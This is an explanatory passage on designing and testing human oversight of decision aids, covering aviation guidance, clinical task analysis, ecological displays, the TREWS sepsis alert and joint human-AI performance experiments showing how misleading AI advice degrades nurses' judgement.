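In civil aviation, the AI Act leaves most of the detail to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance separates systems that assist a person from those that team up with one, and divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the machine does tasks assigned in advance to help the person reach her goal, and reports back. In collaboration, the person and machine work towards a shared goal and can adjust the plan and the division of work as they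 go. The guidance therefore sets higher expectations for a collaborating machine, including that it can support a shared picture of the situation, propose alternatives and give grounds for them. The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on detailed specifications based on it.

### Whether the rules should demand proof

Ben Green (2022) made the main criticism of such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and compared what they expected of overseers with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and by shifting the blame for errors to the overseer. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all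 and show evidence that its planned oversight works.

Much of this criticism applies to Article 14. It requires that overseers be able to notice and reverse errors, but sets no minimum for how often they must succeed. A hospital could give its nurses a stop button, an afternoon's training and a warning about over-reliance, and still not know what share of wrong scores they catch.

The Act can fairly be read as giving regulators grounds to ask for evidence, because it uses the word "effectively" and imposes duties to manage risks and test systems. Technical standards could also specify the tests. But this leaves the most important requirement to documents and officials outside the Act. The US directive is stronger for weapons, though perhaps not for target-list software, because it requires realistic testing. EASA's certification rules for large aeroplanes are the strongest of the three, because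 a manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely do their work with the equipment in the cockpit.

An organisation can plant errors in an exercise to measure how often reviewers catch them. This addresses a more practical objection to Green, that serious errors are too rare to measure, since waiting for real ones would take years. If the organisation hid 100 outdated records among 2,000 targets and the reviewers caught 80, it would know their success rate to within about eight percentage points, at least for that kind of error and under exercise conditions. Joint activity testing, in which people and a machine work together on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly, can supply this evidence.

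The remaining defence of requiring a human decision is that it ensures somebody answers for the result, even when it prevents few errors. This holds only if the organisation can establish who decided, what they knew and what they could have done. Nine months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had published none of this information.

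## Deriving the design from the operator's work

The people reviewing targets in Iran needed to see when someone had last verified each site. This is easy to say after the strike on the school, but designers have to identify such items beforehand, when a machine could display hundreds of things and its operators have time for only a few. Cognitive systems engineers look for these items by studying how experienced people make the hardest decisions and which physical facts limit what anyone can do. The software that scores patients' risk on the surgical ward can serve as an example of this process, from the first interview to the finished screen.

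### Interviewing nurses about difficult cases

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide as they work. In *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022) found 81 articles that applied it to clinicians' decisions. When engineers ask experts how they decide, the answers tend to be vague or to come from a textbook. In the critical decision method, which grew out of Klein's interviews with firefighters, the interviewer asks about one real incident instead.

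The engineer first chooses which people to interview and which incidents to ask about. The engineer would learn little from a routine night, since any competent nurse would have done the same things. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, a study meant to improve the design of decision aids, interviewed 10 specialists whom their colleagues regarded as experts, asking each about a recent case that had been hard to diagnose or treat. For the ward software, the engineer should collect cases where the score misled a nurse and cases where the score was right and the nurse was wrong, so that the design guards against both kinds of mistake.

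The nurse then tells the story, and the engineer draws a timeline and checks it with her. They go through it again, stopping wherever she could have acted differently. The engineer asks what she noticed, what she thought was happening, what else she considered and what she wished she had known. Finally, the engineer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether she would have called the doctor if the man had not been confused, and what a nurse in her first month would have missed. The last question matters because an aid is most useful where experience makes a difference. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* used the method to compare heart specialists with emergency physicians, who treat the same children but know less about their condition.

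For the man who may be bleeding after his abdominal operation, an invented record of the interview might look like this:

| What the engineer records | What the nurse reported |
|---|---|
| Decision | Call the doctor now, or look again in an hour |
| Cues | Breathing up from 14 to 20 a minute since midnight, pale skin, a muddled answer |
| What made it hard | A low score, a steady pulse of 75 and a blood pressure reading four hours old |
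| What she knew | He takes a beta-blocker, which holds the pulse down |
| Likely mistake by a new nurse | Counting the low score and the steady pulse as two separate reasons to wait |

None of her cues would be alarming alone. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the same difficulty in intensive care for newborns. Necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel, kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it, and its early signs look much like those of an immature digestive system. Nurses have to recognise cues that mean little separately but suggest trouble together. A monitor with a separate alarm limit for each reading can't help with that, because every reading may still be within its limit.

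In the interviews, a nurse who now knows that the man was bleeding will probably remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. Interviews about unusual cases also miss the ordinary demands of a shift, so *Designing for implementation*, a 2026 study of hospital trauma care, added interviews about routine work. The engineer should also watch some night shifts, at least to find out how late the blood pressure readings usually are.

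### The abstraction hierarchy

Interviews cover the problems that nurses have already met. Rasmussen's concern was with the ones that nobody has foreseen, and these call for a different kind of study. Work domain analysis describes the thing the operator is trying to control, whatever the task and whoever does it. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy arranges the description in five levels. Going down a level explains how something happens, and going up explains why it matters. For the man on the ward, the levels might be:

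| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supplying his organs with enough oxygen |
| Underlying laws and balances | How blood volume, flow and pressure depend on one another |
| General functions | Circulation, breathing, replacement of lost fluid |
| Parts and what they do | Heart, blood vessels, lungs, drip, beta-blocker |
| Physical form | Colour of his skin, state of the wound, position of the drip |

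The second level explains why the nurse was right to worry. In simplified form,

flow = pulse × volume per beat  and  pressure = flow × resistance of the blood vessels.

Suppose the man's heart normally beats 70 times a minute and pumps 70 ml each time, which makes 4.9 litres a minute. Bleeding leaves less blood to pump, so the volume per beat drops to 50 ml. In most patients the pulse could rise to 98 and keep the flow at 4.9 litres. The beta-blocker holds his at 75, so the flow falls to 3.75 litres, almost a quarter below normal. His body also narrows the blood vessels, including those in the skin, which makes him pale. If this raises their resistance by about 31%, his blood pressure will not change.

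His pulse and blood pressure can therefore both look normal while his organs are short of blood. The nurse who distrusted the steady pulse knew from experience that it could be misleading. An engineer can work this out from the physiology before any nurse has reported such a case, and can also see that a new blood pressure reading might not show whether his organs are getting enough blood.

### Displays that show the limits of safe action

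Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, which turns this kind of analysis into displays. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014), Vicente and Rasmussen wanted to help the operators of industrial plants deal with complexity and with events that the designers had not anticipated. The designer draws the important relations and limits as shapes, so that the operator can see how close the system is to a limit without working it out from separate numbers. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by a contributor to the approach, explains that the name refers to a process of exploring the work and that the resulting displays can look quite different from one another.

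The operator with 25 seconds to turn an uncrewed aircraft away from a helicopter could check only two of the reasons the software listed for turning left. An ecological display would instead shade every heading that brings the aircraft too close to the helicopter or to high ground. She could see at a glance whether the recommended heading is shaded and, if so, where else she could turn. Because the shading shows the airspace rather than the software's reasoning, it would be just as useful if the software gave no advice.

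For the bleeding man, a designer could plot blood flow against vessel resistance and draw a curve through the combinations that give normal pressure. As he bled, the point marking his condition would move along the curve towards a shaded region of dangerously low flow, even though his pressure reading stayed the same. A list of the score's inputs would show only that his pulse and pressure had counted in his favour.

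Ecological displays are vulnerable to bad data. If the software has the wrong position for the helicopter, and the display uses the same position, the shading will match the bad advice. The operator then needs to see where the data came from, as the pilots of the 737 MAX needed to see the readings from both sensors.

#### Two attempts at an anaesthetist's display

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 16 studies of new displays for patient monitors. Clinicians detected or responded to problems faster in 12 of them, though several studies had flaws in their methods.

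One of the least favourable results for ecological displays came from a display by Jungk and colleagues that combined 35 variables from the patient monitor, the ventilator and the drug pumps. Sixteen anaesthetists looked after a simulated patient, either with ordinary monitors alone or with the new display added. Everyone using only the ordinary monitors recognised that the patient was losing blood, but three people with the new display missed it. Eye-movement recordings showed that the display was their main source of information for almost half of the time, so they had not simply ignored it.

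Jungk and colleagues used the eye movements and further interviews to redesign the display. They removed the sections on temperature and fluids, moved the items that people looked at most, and added coloured bars showing the overall state of breathing and circulation. Eight other anaesthetists then tried it. All of them recognised the bleeding, significantly faster than the people with ordinary monitors in the first experiment, but one missed a leak around the breathing tube. The second experiment had no comparison group of its own, so the eight may just have been quicker. Still, both versions came from the same theory, which suggests that the theory alone isn't enough to design a good display.

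An earlier experiment by Effken and colleagues had better results. Six experienced nurses and six students treated simulated patients using two ecological displays and a set of strip charts. With the ecological displays, both groups started treatment sooner, used fewer drugs and kept patients' readings in range for longer. Students using the ecological displays performed as well as experienced nurses using the charts. But Andrade and colleagues point out that the charts didn't resemble a real monitor, and that the researchers had replaced the usual medical terms with simpler ones, which may have put the experienced nurses at a disadvantage.

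#### The cost of a complete model

The main objection to ecological design is that it takes a great deal of work and depends on a complete model. An analyst modelling a power plant can use its designers' drawings and equations, but has no equivalent for a patient. If the analyst leaves beta-blockers out of the model, the display may mislead the nurse about exactly the patients for whom she needs it. An ordinary ward also doesn't measure the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat, so the hospital would have to estimate it or insert a catheter in patients who otherwise don't need one.

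These are good reasons not to build the full plot for a surgical ward, but they don't rule out a simpler display based on the same analysis. Andrade and colleagues describe an experiment by Drews and Doig in which 21 intensive care nurses used a display with eight-hour trends and a shape combining pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, and another 21 used only numbers. The nurses using the display were 30% faster overall and better at recognising septic shock and a blood clot in the lung. The other group saw no trends, so the trend lines may account for much of the benefit. On the ward, a graph of the man's breathing and pulse since midnight would show one rising while the other stayed flat, and would need no new sensor.

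### MITRE's ten themes

A programmer can't build anything from an interview record or a table of physiology. In 2017, researchers at the MITRE Corporation and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to close this gap for military systems. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, sifted 76 research papers, summarised 39 of them, sorted the advice into ten themes and rewrote it as requirements. Applied to the ward, the themes would mean roughly this:

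| Theme | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Observability | The nurse can see which readings the software used |
| Predictability | She can anticipate when it will raise an alarm |
| Directing attention | It interrupts her for changes that matter, while she can still act |
| Exploring the solution space | She can compare responses, such as calling the doctor or measuring again |
| Adaptability | It copes with a loose sensor, or fails gradually |
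| Directability | She can correct an entry or cancel a page |
| Calibrated trust | She knows which patients it tends to misjudge |
| Common ground | She and the software use the same facts about the patient, including his drugs |
| Information presentation | Related readings appear together |
| Design process | Engineers study the ward and try out designs with nurses |

The requirements under each theme are deliberately general. For example, one is that people can enter information the software has not taken into account. McDermott and colleagues made this specific for a military planning tool: an officer could enter how fast the troops could move, given their casualties and loads.

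*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to get such specific requirements from interviews. Each interview lasts about 90 minutes. In the first 30, the engineer describes the planned machine, asks about the hardest parts of the job and the automation already in use, and may ask the interviewee to recount one difficult incident, in less detail than the full critical decision method requires. The engineer spends the remaining hour on questions linked to the themes, such as when the interviewee was last confused about what a system was doing, or which small signs show that things are going wrong.

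The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five people in each role. If the ward aid affects nurses, doctors and the hospital's emergency team, that means 9 to 15 interviews, or about 14 to 23 hours, and the guide warns that analysing them also takes a lot of time. The engineers label each useful statement with at most two or three themes. They can then add details from the interviews to a general requirement, or write a requirement that covers several similar statements. Eight of the ten themes need experts' input, which may be too many for one interview, so the 2017 paper suggests choosing three to five.

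The method can easily turn a wish into a requirement. In one of the guide's examples, a military planner asks for a confidence indication, which becomes a request for confidence levels and an explanation of how the system calculated them. But in the experiment with the Recommender, accurate confidence labels had no overall effect on people's decisions. Before accepting a request like this, the engineer should ask which decision the information would change.

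### From the interview to the screen

The following table takes three findings from the invented interview through to the mistakes that the design should help a nurse catch.

| | Steady pulse | Old reading | Signs without a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview finding | A beta-blocker kept the pulse steady while the man was bleeding | The nurse had to open his chart to find that his blood pressure reading was four hours old | His pallor and confusion worried her more than any number |
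| Decision affected | Whether the low score is a reason to wait | Whether to measure again before using the score | Whether to call the doctor despite the score |
| Requirement | If a patient takes a drug that holds down the pulse, the aid shall mark the pulse as weak evidence and show the trend in breathing beside it | The aid shall show the age of the blood pressure reading and withhold a "low risk" result when it is more than two hours old | The aid shall let a nurse record pallor or confusion in two taps and keep her concern visible beside the score |
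| Screen element | "Pulse limited by beta-blocker", above a graph of pulse and breathing | "Measure blood pressure" in place of the score | Two buttons, and a "nurse concerned" label |
| Failure to catch | The score is low because his pulse can't rise | The score describes his condition at eleven o'clock, not at three | The score leaves out the clearest signs |

The requirements are specific enough to check, but they may still be wrong. If the ward normally measures blood pressure every four hours, the two-hour limit would remove the "low risk" result half the time, and nurses would soon learn to ignore the message. The hospital would have to take readings more often or apply the limit only in the first few days after major surgery. The warning about beta-blockers might lead a nurse to disregard the pulse even when it has risen, although a fast pulse in a patient on a beta-blocker is, if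 anything, more worrying than usual. The warning should therefore appear only when the pulse is normal or slow, but the engineers might not discover this until they test the design with nurses.

Some findings from the interviews are better suited to training than to a screen. A screen can list the beta-blocker, but it can't teach a nurse to notice that a man's answers have become muddled. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes a project that used critical decision interviews to write realistic scenarios for teaching nursing students to recognise sepsis, the body's damaging response to an infection.

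### TREWS, a sepsis warning in daily use

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a real aid much like the invented one. It uses machine learning to estimate from a patient's records whether they are developing sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed American hospital who had all used TREWS for at least six months.

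When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. The screen lists the measurements behind the alert and stars the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the average for all patients and calculating how far the estimated risk would move.

The clinicians had little time for such details. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it just checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits. They didn't expect understanding its logic in a particular case to change their decisions. They had come to trust it from watching how it behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its accuracy. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, clinicians interviewed before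 their hospital built an alert did want to be taught how the model worked and which factors it used, but before it came into use. Both groups' answers fit the idea that an operator can learn most of what she needs to know about a machine before the shift.

What clinicians say they need is weak evidence of what would help them. All eight sleep scorers found explanations useful but still accepted many doubtful suggestions. The TREWS users might likewise be wrong to think they don't need explanations.

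They cared much more about checking the patient. One emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." The developers had learned from early feedback that clinicians might reject an alert if there was nothing yet to find at the bedside, so they designed TREWS to issue an alert only after a sign that an organ was failing. Waiting for that sign uses up some of the time available to act. An earlier warning would be better if people acted on it, but a clinician who examines the patient, finds nothing and dismisses the alert may be slower to respond to the next one. Studying the clinicians' work changed the timing of the alert as well as what the system displayed.

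Henry and colleagues also report two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits, or about one for every 15 visits. It detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Older alerts, which apply fixed rules, are typically right less than 20% of the time. Clinicians evaluated 53% of all TREWS alerts within an hour and 89% eventually, whereas users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. These figures show that staff used TREWS, but the 38% is not an independent measure of its accuracy, because clinicians had already seen the alert when they confirmed sepsis.

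The interviews also have limits, because the twenty participants were volunteers from one hospital, most of them liked the system, and the research team included its developers. Some participants worried that colleagues would let the tool decide instead of assessing patients themselves, which is Bainbridge's concern about fading skills.

A companion study by Roy Adams and colleagues, also published in 2022, examined 6,877 people with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital, by 3.3 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. But the researchers didn't assign response times at random. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, or responded sooner on days when the ward was quiet and every patient got better care. All the patients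 also had alerts, so the comparison can't show how many of them would have died in a hospital without TREWS.

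## Testing the human and the machine together

Most of the evidence about TREWS comes from hospitals that were already using it. A hospital still choosing an aid needs to know how well its nurses will perform with it, especially when the aid is wrong about a patient. The hospital cannot learn this from the aid's accuracy or from the average performance of nurses who use it.

In a hypothetical test, software is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. One group of nurses assesses all the patients without the software, and an equally skilled group assesses them with it. The table shows how many patients each group judges correctly.

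| | Software right (900 patients) | Software wrong (100 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Nurses alone | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Nurses with the software | 855 (95%) | 20 (20%) | 875 (87.5%) |

The software is 90% accurate, and nurses do 7.5 points better with it than without it, so it would probably pass both tests. But the nurses now misjudge 80 of the 100 patients in the middle column, up from 20. They make 60 more mistakes in this group and 135 fewer in the other. If the patients in the middle column are mainly unusual patients who are bleeding or septic, and a mistake about one of them does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a mistake about anyone else, the software has made the ward more dangerous.

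The average gain also depends on how often the software is wrong. These nurses gain 15 points when it is right and lose 60 when it is wrong, so they would break even if it were wrong about 20% of patients. A hospital that treats many more people on beta-blockers than the test included could exceed that error rate.

Few developers test the human and the machine together. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning researchers mostly evaluate the model, and usually only its accuracy. They have done some work on mildly unusual conditions, but very little on how a whole system recovers from a surprise.

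### Ten patients and a misleading percentage

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran one of the largest experiments that separates good machine performance from bad. They published it in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), and described it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

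The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, it also showed an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient would need emergency care, the AI's annotations marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

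Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who became emergencies and low ratings to the others. The researchers compared each result with how well participants told the two groups apart without AI.

Suppose that unaided participants rate their worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. If performance were 100% worse, participants would worry equally about both kinds of patient. On the natural reading of this scale, "120% worse" means a gap of −0.6, not 120% more mistakes, so participants would worry slightly more about the patients who were fine.

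Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. In the example, the three-point gap would grow to between 4.6 and 5.0 points with the most accurate predictions, and would disappear or slightly reverse with the most misleading ones.

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo explains that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any influence the annotations had. Performance fell sharply even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Like the students who used the Recommender, these participants had evidence of the machine's mistake in front of them and did not use it.

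The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy. Nurses who saw its predictions for those cases often rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately might have suggested that the nurses would correct its errors. The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the data, and they reject the explanation that participants were lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI. Concern ratings alone are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a nurse who misreads the data under the AI's influence could give the same rating as one who barely reads them.

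The experiment had 462 participants, whereas most of the laboratory's earlier ones had 20 to 30. But it included only ten patients, so the results for the best and worst predictions may depend on a few of them, and recruiting more nurses would not solve that. Participants also could not go to the bedside, where a real nurse might notice that a patient was pale or confused. The fall of 96% to 120% applies to the most misleading predictions, which may be uncommon.

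Other researchers have found the same pattern, usually in a milder form. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice, and in many of them the incorrect advice made clinicians less accurate. In experiments described in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, and their performance dropped steeply whenever the AI was wrong.

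### How to run a joint activity test

Morey, Rayo and Woods propose that testers of aids for safety-critical work should, at a minimum, evaluate people and the machine together and across the full range of the machine's performance. Their method is joint activity testing. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe its aim as measuring how joint performance changes as the work gets harder, so that testers can also anticipate situations they did not test.

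For the ward software, the testers could sort records of past patients by how hard experienced nurses find them without help. They would then run the software on the same records and sort them again by how well it does. Three levels of difficulty and three levels of software performance make nine combinations. With four patients for each, a nurse who spends three minutes per patient needs an hour and 48 minutes. The set has to include patients whom nurses find easy but the software misjudges, because the Ohio State participants' performance fell most on cases of that kind. It is better to use the software's real mistakes than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot.

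Each nurse should assess half of the patients with the software and half without it, and the testers should swap the halves for the next nurse. Without the unaided half, the testers could blame the software for mistakes that nurses would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that when an AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But physicians who could not see the AI's suggestions made the error it would have suggested in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference could be due to chance, and counting all 29 errors as over-reliance would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

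The testers then plot joint performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this a joint performance graph. Suppose that nurses using one aid are right about 90% of the easy patients, 80% of the moderate ones and 70% of the hard ones, while nurses using another are right about 95%, 95% and 50%. Both average 80%, but the second aid is brittle, meaning that performance holds up and then collapses. A hospital that expects worse cases than the test included should be wary of it. Even a gentle slope does not rule out a collapse with patients harder than those tested.

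#### Recovery from the machine's mistakes

A nurse who accepts a wrong score from the software may still correct the mistake ten minutes later, when the patient's breathing gets faster. Testers can measure this by letting each case continue and adding new signs as time passes. They record how many nurses accept the wrong score at first, and how many of those change their minds early enough for a call to the doctor to help.

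| Of 40 nurses | Misled at first | Recover in time | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Display B | 20 | 6 | 14 |

In this invented result, Display B misleads fewer nurses but leaves more patients without help. Perhaps its explanation for the low score is so persuasive that nurses stop looking. A test that ended with the first judgement would favour the wrong display. The Ohio State experiment collected a rating for each patient, so it is better evidence of how easily predictions mislead people than of how well people recover afterwards.

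Researchers have less experience measuring recovery. A National Academies committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks the people and the machine before, during and after a disturbance in a simulation. The committee found such work promising but wanted more research to validate it.

#### Combining a large test with a small one

Joint activity testing is slow and expensive compared with running an algorithm on stored data. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that AI usually needs a large number of test cases, but people can work through only a few. Testing also tends to come late in development, when changes are difficult.

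A hospital can solve part of the problem by combining the two kinds of test. It can run the software alone on 10,000 records to find out how often it is wrong and for which patients, then use the joint test to find out how well nurses do when the software is right and when it is wrong. If the software is wrong for 10% of patients, and nurses succeed 95% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, their expected average success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%, as in the table at the start. The hospital should still report the 20% separately.

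Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that correcting the cases the software got wrong in a test can introduce new faults, and that no test finds every fault. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from failures nobody has anticipated. On the ward, if a test shows that nurses miss bleeding in patients on beta-blockers, the designers could also look for other drugs and conditions that hide a warning sign, then repeat the test with patients not used in the first one.

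### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

In the invented test, the software alone was right about 900 patients and the nurses with the software about 875, which raises the question of whether combining them is worthwhile. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

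People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pair outperformed both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for different tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that people who are right little more than half the time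 can offer few corrections, and many of their changes will make the answer worse.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (+0.53). Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, and in these the human and AI together again did worse than whichever did better alone (−0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people, though the analysis cannot show that the explanations caused them. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models older than those now available.

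Some teams clearly succeed, although the averages obscure this. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* reports that 21 endoscopists who diagnosed growths from 504 colonoscopy videos followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and that they and the AI did better together than either did alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answering questions with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, whereas Kong and colleagues found the reverse for the same model in their analysis of ChatBench. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues statistically combined diagnoses from clinicians and language models, and the result was more accurate than either group's diagnoses. The clinicians and models must therefore have had different strengths. When people see the advice and make the final decision, they seem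 to lose some of the benefit of combining those strengths.

#### Experiments that give people no chance to learn

One reason may be that most experiments are too short for people to learn when the machine is likely to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave participants such feedback in any condition.

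When people saw explanations but not outcomes, the human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people saw both, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), though the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to +0.48 and the estimate came from only 24 comparisons. None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so some other difference between them may explain the result. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because a nurse who learns each morning which scores were wrong can work out which explanations to doubt, but on a ward such feedback often comes late or never.

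For the ward, the comparison with unaided nurses matters more than the one with the software alone. The software cannot examine a patient or give a blood transfusion, so it cannot replace the nurses. But if it is much more accurate at some part of the work, such as calculating risk from laboratory results, the hospital should consider leaving that part to it. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance like this, too few to show whether it helps.

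### Measures of awareness, workload and trust

Performance shows whether a design works but often not why. Researchers therefore also measure what operators know, how hard they are working, how much they trust the machine and where they look.

| Measure | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-simulation questions | Pause the simulation, hide the screens, and ask about current values, their meaning and what will happen next | Facts the operator would look up when she needed them |
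| Workload ratings | Ask her afterwards to rate effort, time pressure and similar demands | Short peaks, and work she failed to do |
| Trust questionnaires | Ask how far she considers the machine dependable | Whether she rejects its wrong advice |
| Eye tracking | Record where she looks and for how long | Whether she understands what she sees |

Pausing a simulation to question the operator gives the most direct evidence of situation awareness, because researchers can compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. But researchers cannot do this in a real emergency, and the pauses interrupt the work. An operator who has answered a question about blood pressure will probably watch it more closely afterwards. Researchers also have to study the operator's goals and decisions beforehand to know what to ask.

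Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much easier, but people do not know what they have failed to notice. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that the most popular rating scale predicts performance only weakly and does not predict how well people answer objective questions. Critics think the scale largely measures workload. An expert observer can rate operators instead, but sees only their actions, and good performance does not prove awareness.

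A low workload rating can mean that the aid has made the work easier, or that the operator has stopped checking the aid. Trust ratings are just as ambiguous. The sleep scorers rated the AI highly while accepting many of its doubtful suggestions. Eye tracking has a similar weakness. Anaesthetists looked at the 35-variable display a great deal, but three still missed the bleeding.

The measures are more useful together. Suppose several nurses miss a deteriorating patient. If eye tracking shows that they never looked at his breathing rate, the designers could move it. If they looked but could not recall during a pause that it had risen, a graph might help. If they knew it had risen but thought it unimportant because the score was low, the problem is their reliance on the score, and a larger graph would probably not solve it. Few researchers collect enough data to make these distinctions. *Factors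 Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their attitudes and their decisions to accept or reject advice.

### How far the experiments apply to real work

Much of the research on decision aids uses students or online workers, who are easier to recruit than nurses or pilots. It is unclear how much this matters. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine found some studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

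Experts may resist advice more than less experienced people do without being better at judging it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two disagreed, professors switched to the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time and senior trainees 84% of the time. But when professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Rejecting the advice worked poorly here because the AI was very accurate, but the same habit could protect patients from a less accurate AI.

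Experiments also simplify the work. Participants usually have one task, a complete set of data and no colleagues to consult. These conditions could make an aid look better than it is, because people have time to read its advice, or worse, because they have no other way to check that advice.

Most experiments also have a high failure rate, and participants who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. A nurse who has seen several hundred correct scores does not, so experiments may underestimate how often nurses accept a wrong one. Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Participants in the face-matching experiments faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and the researchers note that this may have made participants agree with the AI more readily than people would at work. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

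#### Two live studies in nursing

Tests in real work would avoid most of these problems, but they are rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on systems that their developers or the reviewers associated with AI agents. Thirteen described systems that met the reviewers' definition of agentic AI. These systems worked towards a goal in several steps, adapted to what they found, and either used outside tools, acted on their surroundings or handed cases over to people. Only two of the 13 reports evaluated nurses and AI working together with real patients.

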